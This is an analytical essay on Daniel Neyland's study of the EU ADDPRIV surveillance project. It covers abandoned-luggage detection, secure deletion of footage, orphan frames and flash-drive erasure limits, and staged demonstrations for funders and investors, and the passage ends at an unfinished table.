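# Daniel Neyland on deleting surveillance data and proving that it is gone

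## The surveillance project and what it promised to delete

The sociologist Daniel Neyland spent three years inside a European research project that set out to build an "ethical" video surveillance system. The software was meant to scan camera footage from an airport and a train station, pick out the few scenes that security staff needed to see, erase nearly everything else, and produce a record proving the erasure. In tests at the airport, the automatic deletion left some video frames behind, and the record showed this. Neyland, then at Goldsmiths, University of London, wrote about the project in two papers, *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* (2016) and *Something and Nothing* (2018), and in a short book, *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (2019).

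Neyland gives the partners invented names because they asked for anonymity. SkyPort runs two city airports, StateTrack is a state railway and TechFirm is a large technology company. The computer scientists came from University 1, in Britain, and University 2, in Poland, and a Spanish consultancy managed the work. SkyPort and StateTrack can still be identified, because Neyland gives the number of the EU grant, 261653, in the book's acknowledgements. The grant was worth €2.8 million, and CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists it as ADDPRIV. CORDIS's summary of the final report, *Automatic Data relevancy Discrimination for a PRIVacy-sensitive video surveillance*, names the airport company SEA and the Spanish railway Renfe as the end users. The pilot sites were Milan Linate airport and Villaverde Alto, a commuter station in Madrid. SEA's public website, Milan Airports, also describes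 the project and its promise to remove irrelevant video securely.

The coordinators had written three ethical aims into their bid. Operators would see less footage, the system would store less of it, and the partners would repurpose existing algorithms and camera networks rather than develop new ones. The official documents are hard to reconcile with the last aim. The project's objective, as listed on CORDIS, includes developing algorithms to find suspicious people across many cameras, and the final report credits ADDPRIV with "novel algorithms". The project's computer scientists at first spoke of "dropping in" finished software. They then had to run it on video for tens of hours and rework parts of it, partly because it kept classifying glare from shiny airport floors as abandoned luggage. How far an algorithm could change before it counted as new became a question for the project's ethics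 board, and Neyland's 2016 paper records no final answer.

### Why the coordinators wanted deletion

Deletion appealed to the project's coordinators for legal and commercial reasons. While the project ran, the EU was rewriting its 1995 Data Protection Directive, and the plans included a right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten", for data that an organisation no longer needed for a legitimate purpose. In 2010 the Article 29 Working Party, in which Europe's national data protection authorities met to advise the EU, had proposed an accountability principle that would require organisations to follow the data protection rules and "to demonstrate so to supervisory authorities upon request". Neyland reads the two proposals together as requiring organisations to delete people's data and be able to prove that they had. The coordinators hoped to corner the market for a machine that did both.

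Both proposals became law in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. Article 5 sets out principles for handling personal data, including that an organisation should hold no more data than its purpose requires and keep them no longer than necessary. Under Article 5(2) the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for following these principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 17 gives people the right to have a controller erase their data without undue delay on certain grounds, for instance that it no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. There are exceptions, including one for legal claims. Article 25 makes privacy by design, the idea that a system should protect privacy from the start, a legal duty. The controller must build the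 principles into its processing, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. By default, it must process only the data that each purpose needs and store them only for as long as that purpose needs them.

Article 5 probably matters more than Article 17 for a system that erases footage every day without being asked, because people mostly invoke Article 17 by making a request. None of these articles defines erasure, prescribes a technique for it or requires a deletion log. They bind the controller, which here would be the airport or the railway, and not the company that sells the equipment. The coordinators were counting on controllers wanting to buy proof of deletion from a supplier.

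### One suitcase, from camera to storage or deletion

In the design Neyland describes, the software starts with a model of a check-in hall's fixed features. It compares each incoming frame with this model, a step known as background subtraction. The comparison relies on Gaussian mixture models, which describe statistically the values each pixel normally takes. Pixels outside their usual range form a "mask" over anything new in the scene, such as a traveller or a suitcase left behind. The software then cleans up the mask by erasing stray pixels, filling holes and removing shadow.

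The next step is object classification. The software describes the thing under the mask by about 200 features and compares it with models of people, luggage and harmless movable objects such as cleaners' trolleys and temporary signposts. It draws a bounding box around the object and records the box's size, speed and direction. These records are metadata, which is data the system creates about the footage. A small bag near the camera can fill as many pixels as a large trunk far away, so a calibration converts pixels into centimetres using eleven coefficients, including the camera's angle and zoom.

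At first the traveller and the suitcase move as one object. When that object splits, the rule for abandoned luggage comes into play. Neyland's book prints it as a series of conditions:

- IF an object in a set area counts as luggage,
- IF it is separate from any human-shaped object,
- IF the distance between the two exceeds a threshold,
- and IF they stay apart for longer than a set time,
- THEN the system issues an "abandoned luggage" alert.

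The thresholds were adjustable; the examples in the 2016 paper are 2 or 10 metres and 10 or 60 seconds. Further conditions filter out false matches. If both halves of the split object keep moving, or both are the same size, the software has more likely mistaken two people walking in step for one. The rule is easy to read, but getting it to work on live video proved much harder. Two simpler rules covered people entering forbidden areas and people moving in the wrong direction. The airport and the railway chose the three events together with the computer scientists, and said accident and crime statistics had guided the choice.

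The operator has a single monitor instead of the usual bank of screens. It lists each alert as a line of text, and clicking an alert plays the few seconds of video that triggered it. The operator then tags the clip as relevant or irrelevant.

Operators and their managers complained about this arrangement because they could not tell from a picture of a suitcase who had left it, when, or where that person had gone. The University 1 team responded with Route Reconstruction, a component it had already been working on, which traces a tagged person or object backwards and forwards through the stored video. It starts from the most popular routes through the building, uses the person's speed to work out when they should have passed the neighbouring camera, and searches there for a box of matching dimensions. According to CORDIS, it also compares people's appearance and outputs a ranked list of candidate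 tracks. The operator accepts or rejects candidates until the route looks right. The computer scientists called the resulting strip of footage a "sausage".

The system stores footage that the operator has tagged as relevant, along with the route. All other footage counts as irrelevant data by default and goes to deletion. It consists of the clips that the operator has rejected and the much larger amount of video that never set off an alert. A theft or an assault matches none of the three rules, so footage of it would ordinarily go to deletion too.

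Route Reconstruction also prevented the system from erasing footage immediately. Ten minutes before the alert, the traveller with the suitcase looked like everyone else in the terminal. Such scenes are "apparently irrelevant", in the words of the final report, but useful for prosecuting a crime. The system therefore had to keep everything for a while, and the partners assumed that operators would do most reconstructions within a day of an incident. Neyland, who had studied the participating countries' data protection law, cited Italian principles in proposing that the system delete all irrelevant footage and metadata every 24 hours. The partners adopted that period for the tests. Even if everything worked, the system would at any moment hold up to a day of video of everyone who had passed the cameras.

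Neyland's 2018 paper gives the planned reduction as 95 to 99%, both in what operators would see and in what the system would keep. The 2016 paper gives "perhaps 95%" for deletion. CORDIS estimates that less than 1% of stored surveillance footage is of any use in preventing, detecting or prosecuting crime, but does not explain where the estimate comes from. All of these are planning figures, not measurements. The partners collected video from nine cameras in the arrivals area at Linate. Nine cameras running day and night produce 216 hours of video a day, and the 1 to 5% left for operators would be roughly two to eleven hours.

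### The data needed for deleting data

Sorting footage this way takes a lot of new data. Someone has to map the building's fixed features, mark the forbidden areas and the exits where direction matters, measure the space in front of each camera, and enter the measurements in a database. Route Reconstruction needs another database, of popular routes and average walking times between cameras. Once the system is running, it also produces metadata on every object it tracks. Neyland remarks that the system needed much more data in advance than the old way of working, although operators would end up seeing far less.

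Unlike the maps and measurements, which describe buildings, the metadata describe people. A record of a passenger's dimensions, pace and direction at a given minute can outlast the picture it came from, and Route Reconstruction joins such records into a journey. A system that erased every picture but kept the metadata would save a great deal of disk space and still hold a trace of each passenger, so the list of things to delete grew to include timestamps and the dimensions of bounding boxes, as well as relevant footage once nobody needed it any more. Neyland's list does not include the database of popular routes, which held common paths and average times that do not by themselves identify anyone.

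### Neyland, the ethics board and two kinds of account

Some of the pressure to delete metadata came from the ethics board, which Neyland had proposed before the project began. He lists its members as a Member of the European Parliament working on the new data protection law, two national data protection authorities, two academics who studied privacy, and two members of civil liberties groups. CORDIS names seven people, only one of them from a civil liberties group: the parliamentarian Jan Philipp Albrecht, one official from the Irish authority and two from the Spanish one, Leon Hempel of Berlin's Technical University, Steve Wright of Leeds Metropolitan University, and Charles Farrier of the campaign group No CCTV. The board met three times, first about ten months into the project. At that meeting the data protection officials asked whether the system needed more prior data than before, whether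 it profiled people, and how long it would hold the features of a tagged suspect. Their questions influenced the design, and the computer scientists made sure that nobody could load a person's dimensions into the system beforehand and that metadata would be deleted along with the video.

Because of Neyland's earlier work on surveillance, the coordinator invited him to oversee the ethics of the technology and give an "at least partially" independent assessment of it. The project paid for his work but, he writes, did not shape his results. He worked as an ethnographer, someone who studies a group by spending time within it, and drew on meetings, tests, telephone calls, emails and project documents. One of the data protection officials asked how he could stay impartial. Neyland concedes that his presentations risked steering the board towards a verdict, and he responded by also giving it other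 sources of evidence, including the computer scientists and the system's deletion logs. His double role as ethics overseer and ethnographer matters because the account of the failed deletion is his. As the person responsible for the system's ethics, he had little reason to invent a failure, but as a sociologist of technology he had a professional interest in messy failures.

Neyland declined to judge the system against fixed principles or by its consequences. He thought both methods would treat an unfinished system as if its character were settled, and that by the time the consequences were clear, it would be too late to change most of the design decisions. The project nevertheless had a fixed list, which CORDIS describes as an "ethics scoreboard" of ten legal and six ethical principles that the partners completed after discussions with the board.

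Neyland's approach depends on a distinction between accountability and account-ability. Accountability, in the ordinary sense, is being answerable to others, such as regulators or an ethics board, for what a system does. Whether the airport may keep a clip is a question of accountability in this sense. Account-ability comes from ethnomethodology, the field the sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded to study how people make sense of everyday situations. It refers to the way an activity is made observable and understandable as it happens. For example, people in a queue show by how they stand that it is a queue and where it ends. In the control room, an alert is account-able if the operator can tell what the software has picked out and what to do about it.

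Neyland expected that describing in detail how the system interpreted footage of the airport would let the board ask its builders sharper questions. TechFirm planned a deletion log that had to show the project's staff what the system had just erased and also be something a data protection officer could use as evidence that the footage was gone.

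## Erasing the footage and logging the erasure

Before TechFirm could build a log of deletions, the partners had to agree on what counted as deleting something. On most computers, deleting a file removes the file system's record of where the file is and marks the space as free, but the contents stay on the drive until other data overwrite them. This is unlinking, which Neyland describes as changing the route to the data. It frees up space, which is usually what people want from deletion, but anyone with recovery software may still be able to read the file.

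The partners discussed three more thorough options. Overwriting puts new data in place of the old, corrupting damages the data until no program can read it as video, and expunging removes it from the system altogether. The three overlap, because overwriting a file is one way of corrupting it and can also be an attempt to expunge it.

The computer scientists preferred unlinking, which they considered elegant and which was already available. They thought it would satisfy the project's ethical aims because most other systems deleted data the same way. The coordinators disagreed because they hoped to sell a deleting machine and would struggle to charge extra for something every office computer already did. The ethics board also wanted something more thorough. The computer scientists' argument was weak for footage of airport passengers, who, unlike people deleting their own files, have no say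 in how the data is deleted or how much risk to accept.

With the board's support, the coordinators chose automatic overwriting, eventually on solid-state drives, which store data in memory chips instead of on magnetic disks. At first the project had no such drives, and automatic overwriting did not yet work with the rest of the system.

### The secure erase module

The secure erase module, the component meant to do the overwriting, had three parts: a scheduler, an erase agent and a log generator. The scheduler asks the other components for data that are due for deletion, such as an hour of video from a check-in hall in which nothing set off an alert, and queues them, oldest first. Each request contains a file's full path, a start time and an end time. The end time determines the last block of video that the module will erase in that session.

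The agent then overwrites the data so that nobody can retrieve them from within the system. Neyland adds that this was closer to corrupting the data than expunging them, and that expunging proved hard to automate. Afterwards, the agent compares what it deleted with what the scheduler selected. The log generator records the names of the deleted files, how long the deletion took and which form of overwriting the agent used.

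A separate viewer makes the log readable, and a system administrator audits it. The administrator compares the amount of data deleted with the amount that passes through the system in an average 24 hours, and checks whether any video or metadata remain. Clips that had triggered an alert took longer to reach the module, because staff were to review them by hand at regular intervals before sending them for deletion.

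### The test at the airport

The project tested the module live at the airport, in sessions that also demonstrated the system to security staff. According to Neyland, the system did not gather all the video frames and metadata it should have deleted. Some frames, called orphan frames, remained on the system after the deletion process had run, and the reporting tool continually recorded partial failure. Most of the problems occurred during secure automatic deletion, when the agent should have made the data irretrievable.

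The computer scientists found two ways around the problem. The system could delete all the files automatically if it only unlinked them, but this was the ordinary deletion that the coordinators had rejected. Alternatively, someone at the airport could corrupt the data by hand every day, which might be more complete but took more work. Neither was the product the coordinators had planned to sell, and they began trying to attract investors with market forecasts instead.

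Neyland does not say how many orphan frames there were or what caused them. The first workaround suggests that the overwriting was at fault, because a system that could unlink every file could presumably find every file. But the incomplete gathering of frames and metadata suggests an earlier fault, when the scheduler collected what was due for deletion, and both stages may have failed.

The difference matters because the agent's check can detect only one of these failures. If the scheduler lists 1,000 frames and the agent overwrites 990, the comparison shows that ten were not overwritten, and the log can report it. But if a frame has a faulty timestamp and falls between the end of one session and the start of the next, the scheduler never lists it and the agent never gets a request to overwrite it. The agent's work still matches the scheduler's list, so the log would show a complete deletion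 with the frame still on the drive. The partial failures in the airport log were therefore probably frames that the scheduler had listed and the agent had failed to erase. The log could not have shown how many unlisted frames also remained.

The administrator's comparison of daily volumes does not depend on the scheduler's list, but it is too coarse to find a small number of missed frames. If nine cameras recorded 15 frames a second around the clock, they would produce 11,664,000 frames a day (9 × 15 × 86,400). If 97% of those were irrelevant, the module should erase 11,314,080. If it missed 0.01% of the irrelevant frames, about 1,130 would survive, or 75 seconds of video from one camera.

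The administrator would have to notice that about 1,130 frames were missing from a daily total that varies but exceeds 11 million. If the system kept 3.1% of the footage one day instead of 3%, it would delete about 11,700 fewer frames, ten times the number of orphans. A camera that stopped working for two minutes would change the total by 1,800 frames. The comparison would still catch a large failure, such as one involving a whole day of video from one camera (1,296,000 frames). But one clear frame is enough to show that a particular person was in the terminal, and if nobody removed the orphans, about 413,000 would accumulate in a year at this rate.

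### Overwriting on solid-state drives

The coordinators' choice of solid-state drives created another difficulty. On a magnetic disk, new data written to an address normally replace the old data in the same physical place. Flash memory, which solid-state drives use, cannot be overwritten this way. A drive writes flash in small units called pages but can erase it only in blocks, typically of 64 to 256 pages. When a program overwrites a file, the drive writes the new version to fresh pages and updates an internal map to point the file's address to them. The old version stays on the chip until the drive erases the block containing it. Software that reads the file back gets only the new data, so a check like the agent's would miss the old version.

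Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, measured how much data survives erasure. They filled files with recognisable patterns, applied 13 protocols for erasing single files, some of them government standards, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Every protocol failed at least once, and in their worst runs they left between 4% and 75% of a file's contents on internal solid-state drives and between 0.57% and 84.9% on USB drives. Overwriting all the free space on one drive 100 times still left at least 79% of the deleted data.

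In another experiment, the team saved 1,000 small files to a drive and found up to 16 old copies of some of them. The equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000 to build, and the team estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200. These drives are old and the percentages may not apply to later models, but flash memory leaves old copies behind because of how it works.

Old copies left inside a flash drive probably do not explain the orphan frames, because the project's staff found those frames on the system, and such copies are invisible to the computer the drive is attached to. Any such copies would have been an additional problem, and they would not have shown up in the deletion log. The module's stated goal, that nobody could retrieve the data from within the system, corresponds to what Wei and colleagues call logical sanitization, the lowest of their levels. It protects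 passengers from a curious operator, but not from someone who steals a drive or buys it second-hand and reads the chips.

### The official report and its three drives

The project's engineers knew that solid-state drives were difficult to erase. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes a "three drive strategy" to deal with this. Two drives take turns recording video from the cameras for 24 hours each. While one is idle, the system copies the frames tagged as relevant to a third drive for permanent storage. It then wipes the entire idle drive with the drive's built-in erase command.

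How long a frame survives depends on when it was recorded and when the system wipes the drive. Suppose the drives change over at midnight. The frames on the newly idle drive are then between a fraction of a second and 24 hours old. If the system wiped the drive at once, it would delete the frames at those ages but leave no time for copying. If it waited until just before the drive was needed again, the following midnight, the frames would be between 24 and 48 hours old. In general, a wipe *h* hours after the changeover erases frames between *h* and 24 + *h* hours old.

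An early wipe could leave operators too little time for Route Reconstruction. If a traveller left a suitcase at ten to midnight, the operator would have only the time the copying took to trace them before the footage disappeared. The partners had assumed operators would need roughly a full day with every frame. To allow that, the system would have to keep some frames for two days, and just before each wipe it would hold almost 48 hours of video from every camera. CORDIS gives each drive's recording time as 24 hours but doesn't specify when in the idle period the wipe happens.

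The three-drive scheme has one clear advantage over using the secure erase module file by file. The module deletes only the frames on a list, so any frame left off the list survives, whereas the three-drive scheme deletes every frame that is not listed for keeping. A mistake is therefore more likely to destroy some police evidence than to leave a passenger's picture on the system. The advantage does not extend to the third drive. When relevant footage is no longer needed, the system has to erase it while keeping other files on the same drive, and erasing single files fails on flash. CORDIS also describes the scheme only for video, although the project had promised to delete metadata as well.

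Wiping a whole drive is also only as reliable as the drive's own erase command. Wei and colleagues examined 12 drives, of which eight supported the standard erase commands of the time. One of the eight encrypted its data, so they could not tell whether the erasure had worked. Of the other seven, four erased reliably. Two worked only under certain conditions, but correctly reported an error when they failed. The last reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system. None of the 12 supported a newer block-erase command from the ACS-2 standard, then still a draft. CORDIS cites "ASC-2", evidently a misspelling of ACS-2, as the standard for the project's wipe. Drives that the project bought later may have done better, but someone would have had to test the particular model to know.

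The official documents are much more positive about deletion than Neyland is. CORDIS lists a scheduler, an erase agent and a log generator with the same abbreviations that he uses, so both accounts almost certainly describe the same software. In the official account, the log files certify that the erasure "has been executed correctly". The final report says that the project developed secure deletion "according to the highest security standards", and that during testing at Linate "several issues have been identified and solved", without naming them. A shorter CORDIS article, *Enhancing security and privacy of surveillance cameras*, says that the project's solutions were "validated in real-life scenarios". An ADDPRIV leaflet promises "secure and timely deletion". None of these documents mentions orphan frames or a failed deletion test.

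Both accounts could be accurate. Engineers can develop a deletion system that then fails a test, and deletion may have been among the issues they solved later. The word "validated" is harder to reconcile with what Neyland saw, although the article applies it to the project's solutions as a group. His account of the test deserves more weight than the official documents because he identifies the step that went wrong and describes the workarounds, while the documents give no result for deletion.

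It is unclear whether the three-drive scheme ever ran live. CORDIS describes it among the technologies the project developed but does not mention it in its account of the tests at the airport and the station. Neyland's description of the module includes no alternating drives. It is also unclear whether the engineers devised the scheme before the failed test or in response to it, and whether the airport system was using solid-state drives by then.

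### Destroying the key instead

Current guidance supports the decision to wipe whole drives. The main US reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For most techniques, it now refers readers to other specifications, such as the standard IEEE 2883. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), who wrote the guidelines, explained the reasoning in a draft that July. Flash drives contain spare capacity that ordinary write commands cannot reach. In their example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of memory and the user can access only 900, but user data may be stored on all of it. They recommend wiping a whole device rather than part of it whenever possible, and advise against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, which adds very little protection.

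NIST still covers only one technique in detail, cryptographic erase. The drive encrypts everything before storing it, and the user erases the data by destroying the encryption key. The encrypted data stay on the drive, but nobody can read them without the key. Destroying the key usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive. Some devices can also encrypt different portions of their data with different keys, so the user can erase one portion and keep the rest.

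A surveillance system could use this to avoid most of the difficulties at the airport. It could encrypt each hour of video with a new key, copy the relevant frames and encrypt the copies with a separate key, and destroy each hourly key once the last frame of that hour was a day old. Every frame would then be available for at least 24 hours and none for more than 25, compared with up to 48 for the two alternating drives. An orphan frame would become unreadable with the rest of its hour, even if no scheduler had listed it. The system would also have to encrypt the metadata and destroy its keys in the same way.

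Chandramouli and Hibbard rule the method out if the drive held sensitive data before encryption began, unless someone had wiped them first. Every copy of the key must be destroyed, including backups, and they warn that this is hard to guarantee when software manages the keys, because it often stores them in ordinary files. The erasure is also hard to check. One of the drives that Wei and colleagues examined erased itself this way in less than a second, but taking it apart could not have shown whether the key was gone. They recommend SAFE, which destroys the key and then erases every block on the drive. An examiner can confirm the second step by dismantling the drive and reading the chips, but doing so ruins the drive.

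## Showing the system to experts, operators, funders and investors

The ethics board, the airport's security operators, the EU's reviewers and potential investors had to judge the system from meetings, demonstrations and documents that the project's members prepared. Neyland does not describe anyone outside the project examining a drive to see what was left.

### The ethics board and distributed witnessing

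The project published the questions from the board's first meeting in its minutes and returned to them at the second. Members wanted different things from these meetings. The data protection officials hoped to shape the design. A civil liberties member was more concerned about people's ability to oppose surveillance, and said that it becomes harder to resist legitimately as it becomes less visible. An academic told Neyland that the board needed to understand how the system would work and could not judge it from an abstract account.

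Neyland had meant to offer only a partial view of a system that kept changing, but the board expected an expert opinion, including on whether the system was meeting its ethical aims. The official who asked how he could stay impartial had good reason to, because Neyland had proposed the 24-hour deletion period and so was assessing a design that was partly his own. He also helped to write the project's official reports, including *Report assessing the likely impact of this system on end user organisations* (McCarthy, O'Mahony and Neyland, 2014), which covered the consequences for the airport and the railway.

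His solution was what he calls distributed witnessing, a phrase the sociologist Harry Collins had used briefly in 1987. As Neyland explains in *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System*, the meetings brought together his own account, the computer scientists, the future users, the technology as it then stood, and the deletion logs, so that the board would not depend on one expert's testimony. All these people shared responsibility, over time, for establishing what the system did. Questions that a meeting could not settle went back to the engineers, and some were left for future projects.

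The deletion logs gave the board something to question besides Neyland's word. For example, it considered whether the project could claim that the system reduced stored data if overwriting kept leaving files behind. But having several witnesses helps only if they can notice different things, and here all the evidence came from the project and the log could not reveal frames it did not list. The board could have asked someone independent to search the drives and compare what they found with the log.

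When responsibility is shared, it is also unclear who must act on a bad answer. Neyland records no ruling on the leftover files. According to CORDIS, the board received preliminary results of the ethical assessment at its final meeting, so its members had no later meeting to discuss the finished version.

### Recorded footage for ethics audiences

Neyland also demonstrated the technology to invited ethics experts and to academics at three conferences. He used recordings of project members acting out suspicious behaviour, because airport passengers had not consented to take part. The audience watched the software issue an alert and trace the person responsible. Neyland told them they were watching recordings of actors and asked what they saw as the system's ethical advantages and disadvantages.

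He did not know then how well the footage suited the software. The computer scientists later explained that the software worked best at 15 frames per second, with a high camera angle, steady lighting and no shiny floors. Crowds, sunshine and too much luggage could cause it to make mistakes. The recordings avoided these problems, so the audiences could discuss whether a working system would be acceptable but could not tell how often this one would go wrong. They could have asked for a test on an ordinary hour of airport video. Showing them the pictures would have been difficult without consent, but the project could still have told them how many alerts were correct and how many were false.

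### Six hours at the airport

The airport's security operators were the first to see the system demonstrated on live video. The computer scientists wanted to give them figures showing that the software was at least as effective as the existing system, in addition to its ethical benefits. The operators estimated that in six hours they would normally flag about six items that might be lost or abandoned luggage. The team ran the software on the airport's cameras for six hours before the operators arrived, and it flagged 2,654 items.

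That is one alert every eight seconds. Nobody had time to check them, and the team had to give the result to the operators' manager without an explanation. The computer scientists later examined a random sample and found that the software had classified reflections, sections of wall, a couple embracing and a person studying a departure board as abandoned luggage. The walls were an especially odd mistake because background subtraction should have removed them.

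The computer scientists subtracted the expected six items from the total number of alerts and assumed that the remaining 2,648 or so were wrong. Even on the generous assumption that the software had flagged every real item, only about one alert in 440 would have been correct. Neyland doesn't say how many abandoned items the software missed, and somebody would have had to watch all the footage to find out.

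### What false alerts do to deletion

A false alert in this system wastes the staff's time, as it does in most alarm systems, but it also keeps footage that the system should erase, at least until somebody reviews the clip. If the software misses a suitcase and nobody reports it within a day, the system deletes the footage that would have shown who left it there.

The size of the first problem depends on the length of the clips and the number of cameras. Neyland says only that the clips lasted several seconds, and he does not say how many cameras the test used. Suppose that each clip lasted ten seconds, that no two overlapped, and that the software was watching nine cameras, the number from which the project collected video at Linate. Then:

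- The cameras recorded 9 × 6 = 54 hours of video, or 194,400 seconds.
- The alerts contained 2,654 × 10 = 26,540 seconds, or about 7 hours and 22 minutes.
- The alerts therefore made up 26,540 ÷ 194,400, or about 14%, of the footage.

The project had planned for a share of 1 to 5%. Five-second clips would reduce the share to about 7%, and only clips shorter than 3.7 seconds would reduce it to below 5%. With ten-second clips, the system would have needed about 25 cameras to stay under 5%.

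Operators could reduce stored footage by rejecting the false alerts. But one operator working without a break would need 7 hours and 22 minutes to watch the clips from every six hours of recording, so the airport would have to keep some clips that nobody had reviewed or delete them unseen. Keeping them would mean storing pictures of passengers for no reason, while deleting them could destroy the few that showed a real abandoned bag.

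Stricter thresholds would help only partly. If a bag had to stand alone for a minute instead of ten seconds, the software would send fewer alerts about brief separations, but it would also miss bags that somebody collected or moved within the minute. The longer wait would not help with the walls, because they never move.

Object recognition has improved greatly since then. If newer software eliminated 99% of the false alerts, about 26 would remain, and these and the six real alerts would make up less than 0.2% of the footage. The airport result therefore does not rule out sorting footage this way, but software that raises few false alerts could still miss many events.

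France's recent trial of algorithmic video surveillance ran into this difficulty. A law of May 2023 allowed the police and transport operators to analyse video in real time to protect the 2024 Olympics and other events. The software looked for abandoned objects, among other things. The trial ended on 31 March 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale. Performance varied widely between operators and uses, and missed events were hard to measure.

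The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes all praised the technology. The Sénat nevertheless found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. A later report from the Assemblée nationale shows that French legislators have since returned to the trial in their work on the 2030 Winter Games. An unknown number of missed events would be a bigger problem for the airport system than for the French software, because the airport system also used alerts to decide what to erase.

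### A staged suitcase for the funders

After the operators' test, the partners met to discuss the final demonstration for the EU's reviewers. One of the computer scientists said that the system did not work well enough and suggested using recorded data. Nobody answered, and the scientist then asked the project coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?"

The reviewers had originally been promised demonstrations at both the airport and the train station. The coordinator insisted on live video at the airport but wanted an "idealised version" for the station, and proposed telling the reviewers that there was not enough time to switch the system between the two sites. The station footage would come from the best-placed cameras at quiet times, with one kind of floor and one lighting condition. The computer scientists would also record the software's responses, so they could keep trying until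 they had a set of correct ones and cut out the mistakes.

Project members distinguished between running the software on recorded video and playing back its recorded responses. The software can still fail in front of an audience when it processes recorded video. Playing back recorded responses removes that possibility, so the audience learns only that the software succeeded at least once.

The live demonstration at the airport became increasingly staged. The team chose late morning or early afternoon, when fewer people would walk between the camera and the bag. Staff normally found an abandoned item only about once an hour, so an airport employee in plain clothes would leave one. The computer scientists wrapped one bag in yellow paper, thinking it might stand out better, but it made little difference.

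The software did work reliably in one small part of the airport. At first the computer scientists had to direct the employee with the bag to the right place by telephone. The reviewers would probably have noticed the calls, so the team discussed marking the place with tape that would not show on camera. After two days of rehearsals, the employee could leave the bag there naturally and the software issued its alert.

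At the last preparation meeting, Neyland objected that this was hard to reconcile with accountability and transparency. The partners agreed to tell the reviewers that the incident was staged and that the person leaving the bag worked for the airport. They also agreed to instruct the employee in front of the reviewers.

This was better than letting the reviewers believe that they had seen a real incident, but the disclosures that Neyland lists do not include the chosen spot, the quiet hour, the selected responses from the station or the 2,654 alerts. Reviewers who knew only that the bag was a plant could reasonably have assumed that the software would find it elsewhere in the hall. They could have checked by asking the employee to move it a few metres. They could also have asked how many other alerts the software had issued that day, because they could not tell from one correct alert how many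 others were false.

Neyland cautions against seeing the demonstrations as just deception. He compares them to what Collins called a display of virtuosity, which looks to the audience like an experiment because they never see the failed rehearsals. Many engineers show unfinished technology under favourable conditions, which is fine if the audience knows the conditions. But the official final report on CORDIS goes further and says that the system identifies irrelevant footage "in a precise and reliable manner". That is hard to believe, because a month before its final demonstration the software could still find a suitcase only in a particular spot and at a quiet time.

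### The Exploitation Report for investors

The coordinators spent weeks writing a document for investors, called the Exploitation Report, instead of giving them a demonstration of this kind. Neyland describes the report in his 2018 paper. The coordinators used industry studies they had bought and material they found online to forecast that the market for video surveillance analysis would grow by 15.6% a year between 2010 and 2016. At that rate, it would be about 2.4 times as large after six years.

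They attributed 17.59% of the video surveillance market to the more attractive government customers and a further 11% to transport companies, whose share they expected to grow by 13.39% a year. They ranked Canada and Europe as the most promising regions because interest in privacy was growing there, and the United States as the least promising. They also listed 44 competitors and asserted that none could deliver such a sophisticated product. They presented transport companies as customers who might care about privacy, although the two in the project seemed to Neyland to be losing interest in it.

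The coordinators presented deletion as a way to save money. Governments were cutting their budgets, and a system that deleted most of its footage would need less storage. The report did not mention whether the technology worked.

The savings hardly depended on that. Suppose an airport had been keeping all its footage for 30 days. If it instead kept one full day and 3% of the other 29, it would need space for about 1.9 days of video, a saving of 94%. If false alerts raised the 3% to 14%, it would need space for about 5.1 days and still save 83%. A few orphan frames would take up almost no space, and the coordinators' main financial argument applied just as well to the ordinary unlinking they had rejected.

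Investors could have compared the growth forecasts with other market studies, but they would have learned only about demand for products that worked. To judge this product, they needed the deletion log and the six-hour test results, but the coordinators left both out. Neyland does not say whether anyone invested.

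## What would prove deletion, and what a privacy-by-design claim is worth

The coordinators still wanted to sell a deleting machine, but its log kept recording leftover frames, so they stopped relying on how well it deleted. Neyland thinks that proving data are gone without bringing them back is a conceptual problem as well as a practical one. To argue this, he borrows two ideas from other social scientists, "qualculation" and the "blank figure".

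### Sorting, erasing and the blank figure

The sociologist Franck Cochoy introduced the word "qualculation" for calculation joined with judgement. In Michel Callon and John Law's description, people take things out of their surroundings and put them in one space, such as a spreadsheet or a supermarket shelf. They then relate the things to each other and draw out a result, such as a ranking or a decision. The airport software did this when it cut a suitcase out of the background, compared its position with that of the nearest person, and issued or withheld an alert. Someone had to judge that a bag left alone for sixty seconds deserves attention. Deletion extends that judgement to all the footage without an alert, so any footage the software sorts wrongly is also wrongly deleted or kept.

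In *Demarcation, Disposal, Deletion*, a lecture at the festival Art Meets Radical Openness, Neyland (2016) compared deleting unwanted data with disposing of electronic waste. In both cases, those organising the work struggle to separate what is wanted from what is not. According to the German description of the lecture, algorithms keep pointless data and overwrite important data. Disposal schemes misjudge what discarded equipment is worth, and competition between waste firms hinders responsible disposal. The comparison works well for sorting but less well for proof, because a recycler can show an inspector a crushed computer, whereas a properly erased file leaves nothing to show. Erasing a file also doesn't remove any copies of it.

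The idea of the blank figure comes from Kevin Hetherington and Nick Lee, who developed it from the history of zero. Zero stands for nothing, but it also turns a 1 into a 10, so the whole number system depends on a sign that behaves unlike the others. A blank figure is similarly both present and absent, and it unsettles the order it belongs to. Neyland argues that this is also true of accountable deletion, which must produce both an absence of footage and a log recording that absence. The log was supposed to confirm that the system had kept the relevant footage and erased the rest, but it undermined that order by showing that some frames were still there.

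Neyland applies the term loosely, sometimes to the log and sometimes to the whole deleting machine. It is more useful for thinking about a log of successful deletions than a record of failures, because it isn't needed to explain why failures put off people with a product to sell. An auditor can check a stock list by counting what is in the warehouse, but can't check a deletion log against the file, because the file is supposed to be gone. One way to check is to try to recover the file, but if that works, it brings back the passenger's picture.

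An auditor can avoid part of this problem by feeding marked dummy footage into the system, letting the deletion run, and searching the drives for the marks. Nobody's privacy is at risk if a frame turns up. The test is evidence about real footage only if the system treats both kinds alike, which is a practical matter of test design.

### Three claims about deleted footage

"The footage has been deleted" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

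| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the airport log could offer |
|---|---|---|
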